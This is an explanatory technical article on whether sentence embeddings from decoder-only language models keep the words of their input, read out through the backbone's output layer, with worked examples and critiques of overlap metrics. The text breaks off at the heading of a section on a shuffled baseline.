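# Reading text embeddings through the model vocabulary: do sentence embeddings from decoder-only language models keep the words of their input?

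## From a text to one vector, and from the vector to a list of words

A text embedding is a single vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, that represents a whole sentence or passage. Programs can compare embeddings instead of texts. For example, a search engine can turn a query and a million documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. Many embedders, the programs that produce these vectors, now start from decoder-only language models, which write text one piece at a time. The original language model, called the embedder's backbone, has an output layer that turns a vector into a score for every item in its vocabulary. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) fed text embeddings from eight embedders to their backbones' output layers, and the highest-scoring items were often words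 from the input text.

A text's lexical content is which words it contains, apart from their order and what they jointly mean. Whether we can conclude that the embedding keeps this content depends on how the vector was produced and what the output layer does with it.

### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model works on tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and "Apple", "apple" and " apple" with a leading space can be three different tokens. Less common words take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of such models.

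The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at every position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Part of the update comes from attention, which carries information between positions. In a decoder-only model attention is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. In "The bank was steep and muddy", the hidden state at "bank" cannot reflect that the sentence is about a river, because "steep and muddy" comes later. Only the hidden state at the last token can contain information from the whole text.

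The output layer converts the last layer's hidden state at each position into scores for the next token. Training adjusts the whole model so that these predictions fit a very large body of text. The hidden states are therefore trained for prediction, and a summary of the preceding text is useful only so far as it helps predict what comes next.

### Pooling

A text of $l$ tokens leaves $l$ hidden states in the last layer, $h_1, \dots, h_l$. Pooling is the rule that makes one vector out of them, and the usual rules are all weighted sums:

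$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{l} \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{l} \alpha_j = 1$$

Last-token pooling sets $\alpha_l = 1$ and every other weight to zero. Mean pooling sets each $\alpha_j = 1/l$. Position-weighted mean pooling lets the weights grow along the text:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{j}{1 + 2 + \dots + l}$$

In *SGPT*, Muennighoff (2022) proposed averaging the token states with weights proportional to their positions, so a text of four tokens gets the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later states get more weight because, under causal attention, they have drawn on more of the text. In a model with 125 million parameters, this weighted mean beat both the plain mean and the last token's state.

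Later work on causal embedders mostly favours last-token pooling. *Causal2Vec* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that favour it and also describes its drawback, a recency bias that makes the vector depend heavily on the text near the end. This matters for lexical content because a word in the opening sentence of a long passage can reach a last-token embedding only through attention, whereas mean pooling adds the state at that word directly to the sum.

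Some developers remove the causal restriction so that every position can attend to the whole text, while others keep it. Lin and colleagues found that removing it lowered embedding quality for most of the backbones they tried, but not for Mistral-7B.

### The one-word prompt

Pooling the states of an unmodified language model gives poor embeddings. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseEOL*, tested LLaMA-2-7B on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the human ordering, last-token pooling scored 31.88 and mean pooling 47.06. The state at the last token is geared towards predicting the next token, which may have little to do with the content of a sentence that has already ended.

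Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, made use of that leaning. Their method, PromptEOL, places the text in a template:

> This sentence: "TEXT" means in one word: "

The natural next token is now a word for the whole sentence, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt serves as the embedding. The colon and the opening quotation mark make the model less likely to continue with punctuation, and "in one word" makes it less likely to begin a long explanation with an article. The model's weights don't change. On the same seven collections, PromptEOL scored 74.88.

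The prompt's wording matters a good deal. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the full stop after the missing-word slot in a similar template for BERT, an older model with attention in both directions, the correlation with human ratings fell from 73.44 to 33.89. They hypothesize that the full stop had confined the meaning to one word. The prompt is still in use. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) trained two small networks on vectors from an unmodified Granite-4.2-3B, and a version of the prompt raised validation accuracy from 37.5% to 50.1%, where guessing gives about 25%.

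Jiang and colleagues also matched a hidden state against the model's word vectors. For "A jockey riding a horse.", the best match was a token for "equestrian" when the prompt included "in one word" and "The" when it did not. Neither word occurs in the sentence. The prompt with "in one word" produced the better embedding. Its top token fit the sentence's meaning but was not evidence that the embedding kept a word from the input.

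### Contrastive training

Most embedders in practical use go through further training. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching texts together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and pushes those of other texts apart. With $h$ for the embedding of one text, $h^+$ for its match and $h^-_1, \dots, h^-_N$ for non-matching texts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\cos(h,\,h^-_k)/\tau}}$$

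Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in cosine affect the loss. With $\tau = 0.05$ and one non-matching text, the loss is 0.13 if the match has a cosine of 0.8 and the other text 0.7. If both have a cosine of 0.8, the loss is 0.69, and training moves the vectors until the match has the higher cosine.

The loss formula includes neither the vocabulary nor the output layer, so it doesn't reward vectors that the old output layer can turn into sensible words. Muennighoff removed the output layer altogether, which left the largest SGPT embedder with 206 million fewer parameters than its backbone. If the old output layer can still turn an embedder's vectors into sensible words, that ability is either left over from the backbone's pretraining or a side effect of the embedding training.

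### Current embedders, and why they use decoders

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of embedding models that keep causal attention. They append an end-of-text token to the input and use its last-layer hidden state as the embedding. The three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, produce vectors of 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers. Developers still build on this family. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) starts from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a Persian retrieval model, keeps the Qwen3 Embedding architecture.

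Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 departs further from its backbone. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) took a Gemma 4 decoder, let attention run in both directions and applied mean pooling. A new linear layer, initialized with random values, then turns the pooled vector of 512 numbers into an embedding of 768. That embedding is the wrong length to multiply by the backbone's output layer, so a readout would have to use the pooled vector instead.

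*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that decoders are inherently better suited to embedding text than encoders, which learn by filling in masked words. The study trained both kinds of model from scratch with the same data and parameter counts, then gave all of them the same contrastive training with attention in both directions. In English, at one billion parameters, the encoder averaged 54.77 over five kinds of task and the decoder 52.93. An existing decoder that had already learned from about 10 trillion tokens reached 57.56. These results suggest that developers use decoders mainly because heavily trained ones are available to adapt. Adapting an existing decoder also makes the readout possible, because that decoder, the embedder's backbone, comes with an output layer.

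### The vocabulary readout

The output layer of a typical language model is one large table, the unembedding matrix, with a row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. Each row has as many numbers as a hidden state. The score of token $t$ for an embedding $h$ of dimension $d$ is the dot product:

$$s_t = u_t \cdot h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_{t,i}\, h_i$$

A vocabulary readout computes this score for every token and sorts the tokens from highest to lowest. The top tokens are the embedding's aligned tokens. Nie and colleagues took the matrix from each embedder's backbone and used the plain dot product, even for embedders that compare texts by cosine similarity.

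Because the operation is linear, pooling passes straight through it:

$$u_t \cdot h = \sum_{j=1}^{l} \alpha_j\,(u_t \cdot h_j)$$

For an unmodified backbone, $u_t \cdot h_j$ is the model's score for $t$ as the next token after position $j$. With last-token pooling, the readout is therefore the model's prediction of what follows the text, and with PromptEOL it is the prediction of the one-word answer. With mean pooling, the readout ranks tokens by their average next-token score across the text. A good language model gives high scores to many of the words that do come next, and those words are in the text. Some overlap between the readout and the text can therefore arise from ordinary next-token prediction, without any step that condenses the text. After contrastive training the equation still holds, but the hidden states have changed, so their scores may no longer be next-token predictions.

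Language models normally convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_t = e^{s_t} / \sum_v e^{s_v}$. The denominator is the same for every token and the exponential is an increasing function, so tokens have the same order by probability as by score. Multiplying $h$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies every score by $c$, which also preserves the order. Scaling an embedder's vectors to length one therefore doesn't change their aligned tokens, though it makes the probabilities flatter or sharper.

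Normalisation inside the model, however, can change the ranking of words. Most models apply a final normalisation layer just before the unembedding matrix. The common RMS form divides the vector by its overall size, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can change it. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. A vector from the end of the last layer has normally been through this step already, but a vector from an earlier layer has not. Training-free methods often use earlier layers. Lin and colleagues, for example, used layer 27 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 in *ReverseEOL*. Such a vector needs the final normalisation before it is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, because otherwise its coordinates are on the wrong scale.

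### A toy readout

Suppose a model has vectors of three numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens, and the embedding of "A jockey riding a horse" is $h = (2, 1, -1)$. All values are invented.

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Score | Softmax probability | Score if the third coordinate of $h$ shrinks to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equestrian | (1, 1, −0.5) | 3.5 | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| the | (0.5, 0, −2) | 3.0 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
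| horse | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| riding | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| tax | (−1, 0.5, 1) | −2.5 | 0.001 | −1.7 |

The score for "horse" is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.5. Scaling $h$ to length one divides all five scores by about 2.45. The probability of "equestrian" falls from 0.45 to 0.32, but the ranking stays the same.

The last column imitates a final normalisation layer whose learned factor for the third coordinate is 0.2. Applying that layer moves "the" from second place to fourth, behind both words of the source. The token "the" scores high without the layer because of one large number in its row. Dividing each score by the length of the token's row, as a cosine would, also drops it to fourth. Common words also crowd real lists, for reasons related to a few dominant directions in the vectors.

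The overlap in the example depends on how many of the top tokens are counted. Neither of the top two occurs in the source, but two of the top four do.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The readout descends from the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020 with the model GPT-2. ("Logit" is the usual name for a score before softmax.) The idea was to apply the output layer to hidden states halfway through the model, in order to see which next token the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

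$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. It can work because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to use the same coordinates in similar ways.

Belrose and colleagues found this method unreliable for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and that OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token at the same position rather than a plausible next token. Source words in an embedding's list may therefore result from the particular model and layer, and do not necessarily show that the embedding summarizes the text.

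Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and then applies the old formula:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A tuned lens applies a correction fitted to make its output match the model's own final predictions as closely as possible. Even with this correction, early layers yield mostly very common words. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to Pythia-6.9B. At the first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in the language more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the final predictions.

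An embedder that pools the last layer avoids most of these problems, because the unembedding matrix was trained on that layer's output. But contrastive training has since changed the embedder's weights without updating the matrix, which creates a different problem. Belrose and colleagues found that corrections fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. This makes a readable embedding plausible but doesn't guarantee one, because a chat model still predicts next tokens, whereas contrastive training drops that objective.

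### Readable, recoverable, used

"Does the embedding keep the words?" can mean three things, and the evidence answers them differently.

Keeping the words of the input can mean that they are readable with the model's own output layer. The vocabulary readout tests this without further training, so none of the words in the list come from a decoder trained to guess them.

It can also mean that some decoder, of any kind, could recover the words from the vector. In the toy case, swapping the first and third coordinates of the embedding gives $(-1, 1, 2)$. The top token is now "tax", with a score of 3.5, and the score of "horse" falls below zero. No information is lost, because swapping the coordinates back restores the old list. If an embedder made this swap for every text, the cosines between texts and the contrastive loss would not change. Words missing from a readout may therefore still be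 in the vector. To find them, researchers train a decoder on many pairs of embeddings and texts, but the decoder's results are also open to doubt. Belrose and colleagues warn that a probe, a small model trained to extract something from hidden states, can pick up features that the model does not use.

Finally, the question can be whether the words affect which documents the embedding retrieves and which sentences it places close together. Neither kind of decoding answers that. For example, "the" may score high for every text in a collection because all the embeddings share a large common component. That component adds nearly the same amount to every comparison, so it has little effect on which document ranks first. Conversely, Lincroft and colleagues point out that information a language model relies on may never appear among its top tokens.

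Testing whether encoded information is used requires an intervention. For a language model, Lincroft and colleagues describe replacing a hidden state from a prompt about the Colosseum with the corresponding state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then checking whether the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris. For a text embedding, the comparable test is to remove or alter the part of the vector that carries a word and check whether the text's nearest neighbours change.

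## How many of the top tokens occur in the source text

If the words of a text are readable in its embedding, many of the aligned tokens should occur in the text. The same list can give a low or a high number of matches, depending on how far down the list one counts and whether "parrot" counts as a match for "parrots".

### The measures

Let $D$ be the collection of texts. For a text $s$ in $D$, let $T_s$ be the set of distinct tokens that the backbone's tokenizer cuts $s$ into, and let $A_s^K$ be the top $K$ tokens in the vocabulary readout of the embedding of $s$. Vertical bars denote the number of tokens in a set.

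Hit@K is the fraction of texts for which at least one of the top $K$ tokens is in the text:

$$\text{Hit@}K = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|A_s^K \cap T_s| > 0\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. A text with one match counts the same as a text with ten.

The share of top-K tokens in the text counts all the matches:

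$$\text{Share@}K = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \frac{|A_s^K \cap T_s|}{K}$$

The Local Alignment Rate, which Nie and colleagues proposed together with Hit@K, is the same share with a different list length for each text. It sets $K$ to the number of distinct tokens in the text, $K_s = |T_s|$:

$$\text{LAR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \frac{|A_s^{K_s} \cap T_s|}{K_s}$$

Because the list and the text now have the same number of distinct tokens, the rate is both the share of the list found in the text and the share of the text's distinct tokens found in the list. It reaches 1 only if the list contains every token in the text, including commas and words like "the". An embedding whose list contained only the text's important words would score well below 1.

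Their last measure, the Global Alignment Rate, covers a whole collection. It pools the matches from all texts, counts each distinct token once, and divides by the number of distinct tokens in the collection:

$$\text{GAR} = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{s \in D} (A_s^{K_s} \cap T_s)\big|}{\big|\bigcup_{s \in D} T_s\big|}$$

The local and global rates can move in opposite directions. Take 1,000 texts with 20 distinct tokens each and 10,000 distinct tokens between them. If every list matches its text only on "the" and "of", the local rate is 2/20, or 0.1, and the global rate is 2/10,000. If every list instead matches its text on two words that no other list matches, the local rate is still 0.1, but the global rate is 2,000/10,000, or 0.2. The global rate therefore mainly measures how varied the matched words are across texts. It also favors common words, because a word that occurs in 500 texts counts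 as covered after a single match.

### One sentence counted by hand

Suppose an embedder turns "The parrots ate the ripe mangoes" into a vector with the invented readout below, and that every word is a single token.

| Rank | Aligned token | Exact match | Match by stem or lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | parrots | yes | yes |
| 2 | parrot | no | yes (parrots) |
| 3 | birds | no | no |
| 4 | mangoes | yes | yes |
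| 5 | fruit | no | no |
| 6 | mango | no | yes (mangoes) |
| 7 | eating | no | yes (ate) |
| 8 | tropical | no | no |
| 9 | ripe | yes | yes |
| 10 | food | no | no |

Exact matching finds 3 of the top 10 tokens in the text, a share of 0.3. Hit@10 is 1, and it would still be 1 if "parrots" were the only match.

Matching by stem or lemma gives 6 of 10. A stem is what remains of a word after a program trims its ending, and a lemma is its dictionary form. Trimming alone would give 5, because it turns "eating" into "eat" but leaves "ate" unchanged. Matching those two words requires a dictionary that lists "ate" under "eat". Matching by stem or lemma can also count one source word twice, and here the six matches correspond to only four words of the sentence.

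The sentence has six distinct tokens, counting "The" and "the" separately, so the Local Alignment Rate uses only the top six entries. Two of them, "parrots" and "mangoes", are in the sentence, which gives a rate of 2/6, or 0.33. "Ripe" is in ninth place, so it no longer counts.

Short texts also limit the count. The sentence has six distinct tokens, so exact matching could find at most 6 of the top 10. The readout ranks only tokens in the vocabulary, so if the tokenizer split "mangoes" into "mang" and "oes", those pieces could rank high but the whole word could not appear on the list.

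### Eight embedders and their backbones

In a study published in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Nie and colleagues applied Hit@10 and the two alignment rates to eight embedders made from four backbones.

| Embedder | Backbone | How developers adapted it | Attention | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPT (NLI) | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | contrastive training on sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other | causal | weighted mean |
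| SGPT (MS MARCO) | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | contrastive training on search queries and passages | causal | weighted mean |
| OPT with PromptEOL | OPT, 1.3 billion | prompt only | causal | last token |
| OPT with PromptEOL, trained | OPT, 1.3 billion | prompt and contrastive training | causal | last token |
| LLaMA with PromptEOL | LLaMA, 7 billion | prompt only | causal | last token |
| LLaMA with PromptEOL, trained | LLaMA, 7 billion | prompt and contrastive training | causal | last token |
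| GritLM | Mistral, 7 billion | contrastive training alongside next-token prediction | both directions | mean |
| LLM2Vec | Mistral, 7 billion | filling in masked tokens, then contrastive training | both directions | weighted mean |

They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia texts and computed the readout of each text's embedding, both for each embedder and for its unmodified backbone with the same pooling rule. Any difference between an embedder and its backbone therefore comes from the prompt or the training (or, for GritLM and LLM2Vec, partly from the change of attention). They got similar results on 10,000 texts from SNLI, a collection of short sentences for testing inference, and on 10,000 documents from MS MARCO, a collection built around search queries.

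Hit@10 was high for all the embedders and for all the backbones except LLaMA, so a model can produce a match without being trained as an embedder. The measure is too coarse to distinguish a good list of tokens from a mediocre one. If each of the ten tokens had a one-in-five chance of being in the text, independently of the others, about 89% of texts would have at least one match. With a one-in-two chance, 99.9% would.

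LLaMA may be an exception because its last-token readout is a next-token prediction. For a sentence about a video game's music, the top tokens that Nie and colleagues list include "He", "She", "It" and "This", which are plausible openings for the next sentence but do not occur in capitalized form in the input. This can't be the whole explanation, because OPT uses the same pooling and gives a similar list, yet its Hit@10 was high.

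The embedders had a low Local Alignment Rate, but their Global Alignment Rate was higher than the backbones'. The comparison is cleaner among the PromptEOL models, where two differ from the other two only in contrastive training. In both OPT and LLaMA, that training lowered the local rate and raised the global one. Fewer of the top tokens matched the input text, but the matches across the collection covered a wider range of words.

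The video-game sentence, which says that the game company Ubisoft wanted music with Persian elements, shows how this can happen. GPT-Neo's top ten tokens include "in", "the", "to" and "as", which all occur in the sentence but also in a great many others. The top ten of the SGPT embedder trained on labelled sentence pairs include "Persian", "music", "Music", "musical", "Persia" and "Iranian". Only "Persian" and "music" are exact matches, so the embedder scores 2 and its backbone, GPT-Neo, scores 4, even though the embedder's list clearly describes the sentence better. Ignoring capitals and word endings adds "Music" and "musical", which only raises the embedder's score to 4.

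Nie and colleagues conclude that embedders align with more diverse and more meaningful tokens than backbones do. The higher global rate supports the claim about diversity. None of the three measures distinguishes meaningful tokens from meaningless ones, so the claim about meaningfulness depends on reading the token lists and on a separate analysis of word classes.

### Nouns, names and adjectives

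For that analysis, Nie and colleagues took 500 query-document pairs from MS MARCO, to cover both short and long texts, and read out the top five tokens of each text's LLM2Vec embedding. They used a program to divide each text into words and label each word's part of speech, then split each word into tokens with the embedder's tokenizer. A word counted as a "parent word" if any of its tokens was among the top five.

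The parent words were mostly nouns, proper nouns and adjectives. They were spread more evenly across named-entity types (people, places, dates and so on) and grammatical roles such as subject and object. The paper reports similar results for the other embedders.

This is good evidence that the matches in LLM2Vec are not mainly "the" and "of", and it fits the rise in the global rate. But the procedure favours long and rare words. A name that the tokenizer splits into four pieces has four chances of matching one of the top five tokens, while a common word in a single piece has one. Some of the proper nouns may be among the matches for this reason. The analysis also covers only the words that match, so it doesn't show how many nouns in the text go unmatched. In a document of several hundred words, five tokens can match only a few of them.

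Verbs and connecting words are not among the dominant classes. A list of nouns and adjectives can show the topic of a text without showing what the text claims. In one SNLI-style example, the gross national product was less than the gross domestic product because income from abroad was less than payments abroad. LLM2Vec's top ten tokens include "income", "payments", "world" and "less", but the list doesn't show which quantity was less than which.

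### About half of the top ten

The clearest figure for the share of top tokens that occur in the source text comes from An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Text2Token*, which is mainly about a new way to train embedders. In an appendix, they took the top ten aligned tokens for each of 1,000 sampled Wikipedia texts and checked which ones occurred in that text. Share@10 was a little under 0.5, and most texts had between 4 and 6 matches.

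This result and the low Local Alignment Rate can both hold if matches are concentrated near the top of the list. For a Wikipedia sentence with 30 distinct tokens, for example, the local rate covers the top 30 entries. If five of the first ten match and only two of the next twenty do, Share@10 is 0.5 and the local rate is 7/30, or 0.23. But the two studies may not have tested the same embedders, and they are not fully independent, since all three of the earlier study's authors also worked on *Text2Token*.

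A more serious weakness of the count is that the appendix doesn't name the embedder it came from. The appendix shows example lists from LLM2Vec, GritLM and Llama2vec, another adapted decoder, just before giving the numbers, and the count may come from any of these. It also doesn't state whether a match had to be the identical token or could differ in capitalization or by a plural ending.

One of the example lists shows how much the rule matters. The text is about the discovery of "Gold in Ballarat" and a migration from South Australia to the goldfields. For the version of LLM2Vec built on Mistral and trained without labelled data, the top ten tokens are four variants of "gold", three of "ball", two of "South", and "balls". The variants differ only in capitalization and in whether they begin with a space. If the tokenizer splits "Ballarat" after "Ball", the number of matches depends on the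 rule as follows.

| Rule for a match | Matches among the top 10 |
|---|---|
| The identical token is in the text | 3 |
| The token is a whole word of the text, ignoring capitals and spaces | 6 |
| The token is a word or a piece of a word in the text, ignoring capitals and spaces | 9 |
| As in the previous row, but word endings may also differ | 10 |

So "4 to 6 of 10" could describe an embedder whose lists are full of variants of source words, or one whose lists contain many other words, depending on the rule. The strict rule is the natural reading of a token "in the original text", and Nie and colleagues use it in their formulas, which compare sets of tokens with no allowance for endings. They used stems and lemmas only to colour their printed lists: green for an exact match, yellow for a match by stem or lemma, and red for no literal connection. All three of their measures count a yellow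 token as a miss.

The table also shows that a token can match the text without matching a whole word. In a sentence about Ballarat, "ball" matches part of the name but is not part of the content. Another of An and colleagues' texts describes the noori, a stringed instrument, and the token "No" ranks high for several embedders because it is the first piece of "Noori". A reader who saw only the list would take it for a negation. An exact match on such a piece is evidence that the vector keeps something about the text's spelling, but weak evidence that it keeps the word, since the same piece begins many other words.

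### Misses that are related to the text

Roughly half of the top ten tokens, then, are not in the text, but many of these are related to it. One of Nie and colleagues' examples is a sentence about a game that came out on the Game Boy Advance and several other systems in 2003. The aligned tokens include "Nintendo", which is not in the sentence. Nintendo makes the Game Boy, and the model must have learned the connection in training. For the sentence about national product, the tokens from the SGPT embedder trained on search data include "Krugman", the surname of a well-known economist. For the noori text, which compares the instrument's sound to that of a djembe, a type of drum, LLM2Vec's first token is "drum".

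An and colleagues sort the tokens in such lists into those in the text, those related to it in meaning, and those unrelated to it, and they find very few in the last group. The boundary between related and unrelated is a matter of judgement. They count "what" as a reasonable token for the noori text because the text introduces an instrument, and by that standard few tokens would count as unrelated. Their examples also include a poor list. For a short biography of an Australian cricketer, the version of LLM2Vec built on Llama-3-8B and trained without labelled data gives "cricket" followed by fragments such as "XHR", "eper" and "ohan". The version with the same backbone trained with labelled data gives "cricket", "Work" (from the player's surname, Workman) and "Australia".

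A related word can also mislead someone trying to guess the text from the list of top tokens. For the sentence about national product, "poverty" is among the top tokens of the other SGPT embedder, the one trained on labelled sentence pairs. The word is close to "income" and "less" taken separately, but the sentence is about accounting, not poverty.

Other misses resemble the text in spelling. For a text about a book on the history of the band Henry Cow, the top tokens from the LLM2Vec embedders include "cow", "cows", "hen" and "Henri", although no animal occurs in the text. A vector that represented only the meaning of the passage would be unlikely to favour "cows" over "guitar", so lists like this one are among the better signs that embeddings keep something of the words themselves as well as the topic.

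The top tokens can also be words that the source text doesn't contain. Nie and colleagues gave LLM2Vec the sentence "I had a great time watching the film this afternoon." Its top five tokens were "afternoon", "cinema", "movie", "Movie" and "movies". Only "afternoon" occurs in the sentence, and three of the other four are forms of "movie", a synonym of the word the writer used. A reader of the list would correctly guess that the text is about seeing a movie in the afternoon, but not that it used the word "film".

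Such substitutions are likely because of how the readout computes scores. If the unembedding matrix's rows for "film" and "movie" point in nearly the same direction, any embedding that gives one a high score also gives the other a high score, and small differences between the rows decide which comes first. Matches are ambiguous for the same reason. When "music" is the top token for a text that contains "music", the embedding may encode that particular word, or it may encode a musical topic for which "music" happens to score highest. Counting matches in ordinary texts can't separate these possibilities, because writers mostly use the usual word for their topic. A better test would use pairs of texts that differ in a single synonym and check whether the top token changes with the word.

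Some tokens would match many texts by chance, whatever the embedding contained. A share of one half therefore means little unless we know what share of the same tokens occurs in unrelated texts, which neither study reports.

### Embedders without the effect

Nie and colleagues call the phenomenon universal in their abstract, but they could not observe it in embedders built on older BERT-type encoders, such as SBERT and SimCSE. This narrows the claim considerably. Such encoders were the standard basis for text embeddings before developers turned to decoders.

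Nie and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that a model with few parameters has to change more to become an embedder, which moves its vectors further from those its original output layer can decode. The other is that the readout omits part of BERT's output layer. The decoders use a single matrix, but BERT applies another trained transformation to the hidden state before comparing it with the token vectors. Multiplying a BERT embedding directly by the token vectors skips that transformation, which could make the readout fail, much as a readout from a decoder's middle layer fails without the final normalisation.

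The second conjecture has some support, since BERT-based retrievers yield readable words when their embeddings are read through the complete output layer. But the embedders that failed are small encoders, and the eight that succeeded are decoders with at least 1.3 billion parameters, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of design. SGPT also has a version with 125 million parameters, which is about as small as BERT but has the simple output layer of a decoder. A readable list from that model would count against size as the explanation, and an unreadable list would count against the output layer.

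In either case, the failure shows only that this way of reading the vector doesn't recover the words. A small encoder's embedding may hold as many of the source words as LLM2Vec's does, in a form that can't be read through its token vectors. All eight embedders work in English, and their four backbones date from 2023 or earlier, so the counts do not cover current families such as Qwen3 Embedding.

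## What an overlap rate must be compared with

A list unrelated to a text can match it almost never or almost every time, depending on how we choose the list.

### Random tokens and common tokens

Suppose a program draws ten tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, all equally likely, and the text has 30 distinct tokens. Each draw has a chance of 30/32,000 of being in the text, so

$$P(\text{at least one match}) \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{30}{32{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.0093$$

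or about 0.9%. The expected Share@10 is 30/32,000, which is less than 0.1%. By this standard, an embedder that matches half of its top ten tokens does more than 500 times better than chance.

The standard is wrong because neither texts nor readouts use the vocabulary evenly. Gupta and colleagues tokenized English Wikipedia with the tokenizers of four language models, and the ten most frequent tokens made up 23–25% of the total. Suppose a readout returned those same ten tokens for every text. If each position in a text were independent of the others, a 30-token text would contain none of the ten with a probability of at most $0.77^{30}$, or about 0.0004, so the fixed list would have a Hit@10 above 99.9%. Positions in real texts are not independent, and a headline may contain no common words, but in ordinary English prose the score stays near 100%.

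The fixed list also does well on Share@10. If the ten tokens were equally frequent, at 2.4% each, a text of 30 tokens would contain any given one with probability $1 - 0.976^{30}$, so the expected share would be 0.52. Uneven frequencies lower this somewhat. With invented frequencies from 5% down to 0.5%, the expected share is 0.46 for a text of 30 tokens and 0.78 for a text of 100. An and colleagues found a share of a little under one half, which a list that ignores the text could also reach. Their example lists contain mostly content words, so their matches are clearly of another kind, but readers can't tell this from the share alone.

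Unmodified language models often produce something close to the fixed list. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, read out embeddings of a short passage from Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral models and found mostly frequent, uninformative tokens at the top. They also constructed a vector that stands for no text in particular. If $\hat p$ holds the frequency of each token in a large open corpus, the vector is

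$$\hat h = \log(\hat p)\, W_U^{+}$$

where $W_U^{+}$ is a pseudo-inverse, which finds the vector whose scores come closest to the logarithms of the frequencies. Wu and colleagues wanted this vector in order to study common tokens, but its readout could also serve as a common-token baseline fitted to a particular model.

### Words the model predicted before reading them

With mean pooling, the readout of an unmodified backbone averages the next-token scores from all positions. We can work out exactly what such an average rewards. At position $j$, the score of token $t$ equals the logarithm of its next-token probability $p_j(t)$ plus a constant $c_j$ that is the same for every token. Averaging over a text of $l$ tokens gives

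$$u_t \cdot h = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \log p_j(t) + c$$

where $c$ is the average of the constants and doesn't affect the ranking. The readout therefore ranks tokens by their average log-probability.

This average favours tokens that are fairly likely everywhere over tokens that are very likely in one place. Suppose that in a text of 20 tokens "the" has a probability of 0.05 at every position, while "Persian" has a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.00001 at the other 19. The average log probabilities are −3.0 for "the" and −11.0 for "Persian". That is why Nie and colleagues got lists full of "the", "in", "and" and commas from GPT-Neo and Mistral with mean or weighted mean pooling. A content word gets into such a list only if the model gives it a fairly high probability at many positions, for instance when the text has a narrow topic and the word is likely to recur.

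The same formula shows how a source word can score well without having been stored. In a causal model, the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. After "The parrots ate the ripe", the state may give "mangoes" a high score before the model has processed that word. Mean pooling adds this prediction to the embedding. If the next word is "mangoes" and it reaches the top ten, it counts as a match, even though that state received nothing from it. To measure how much of a word's score comes from such predictions, one can split the sum at the word's first occurrence, because only the states from that position onward can have received the word.

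With last-token pooling, a backbone's top tokens are mainly likely openings for the next sentence, and even these can match words in the input. For a sentence about the operating costs of Disney's theme parks, LLaMA's top ten tokens included "Disney" along with "This", "That" and "If". The match on "Disney" shows that some information passed from the text to the vector, but it counts a word that might start the next sentence.

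Contrastive training does not reward these predictions, and bidirectional attention gives a state direct access to the next word. The confound should therefore be weaker in trained embedders than in their backbones. Counting matches for the backbone as well would help show how much of it remains.

### The shuffled baseline

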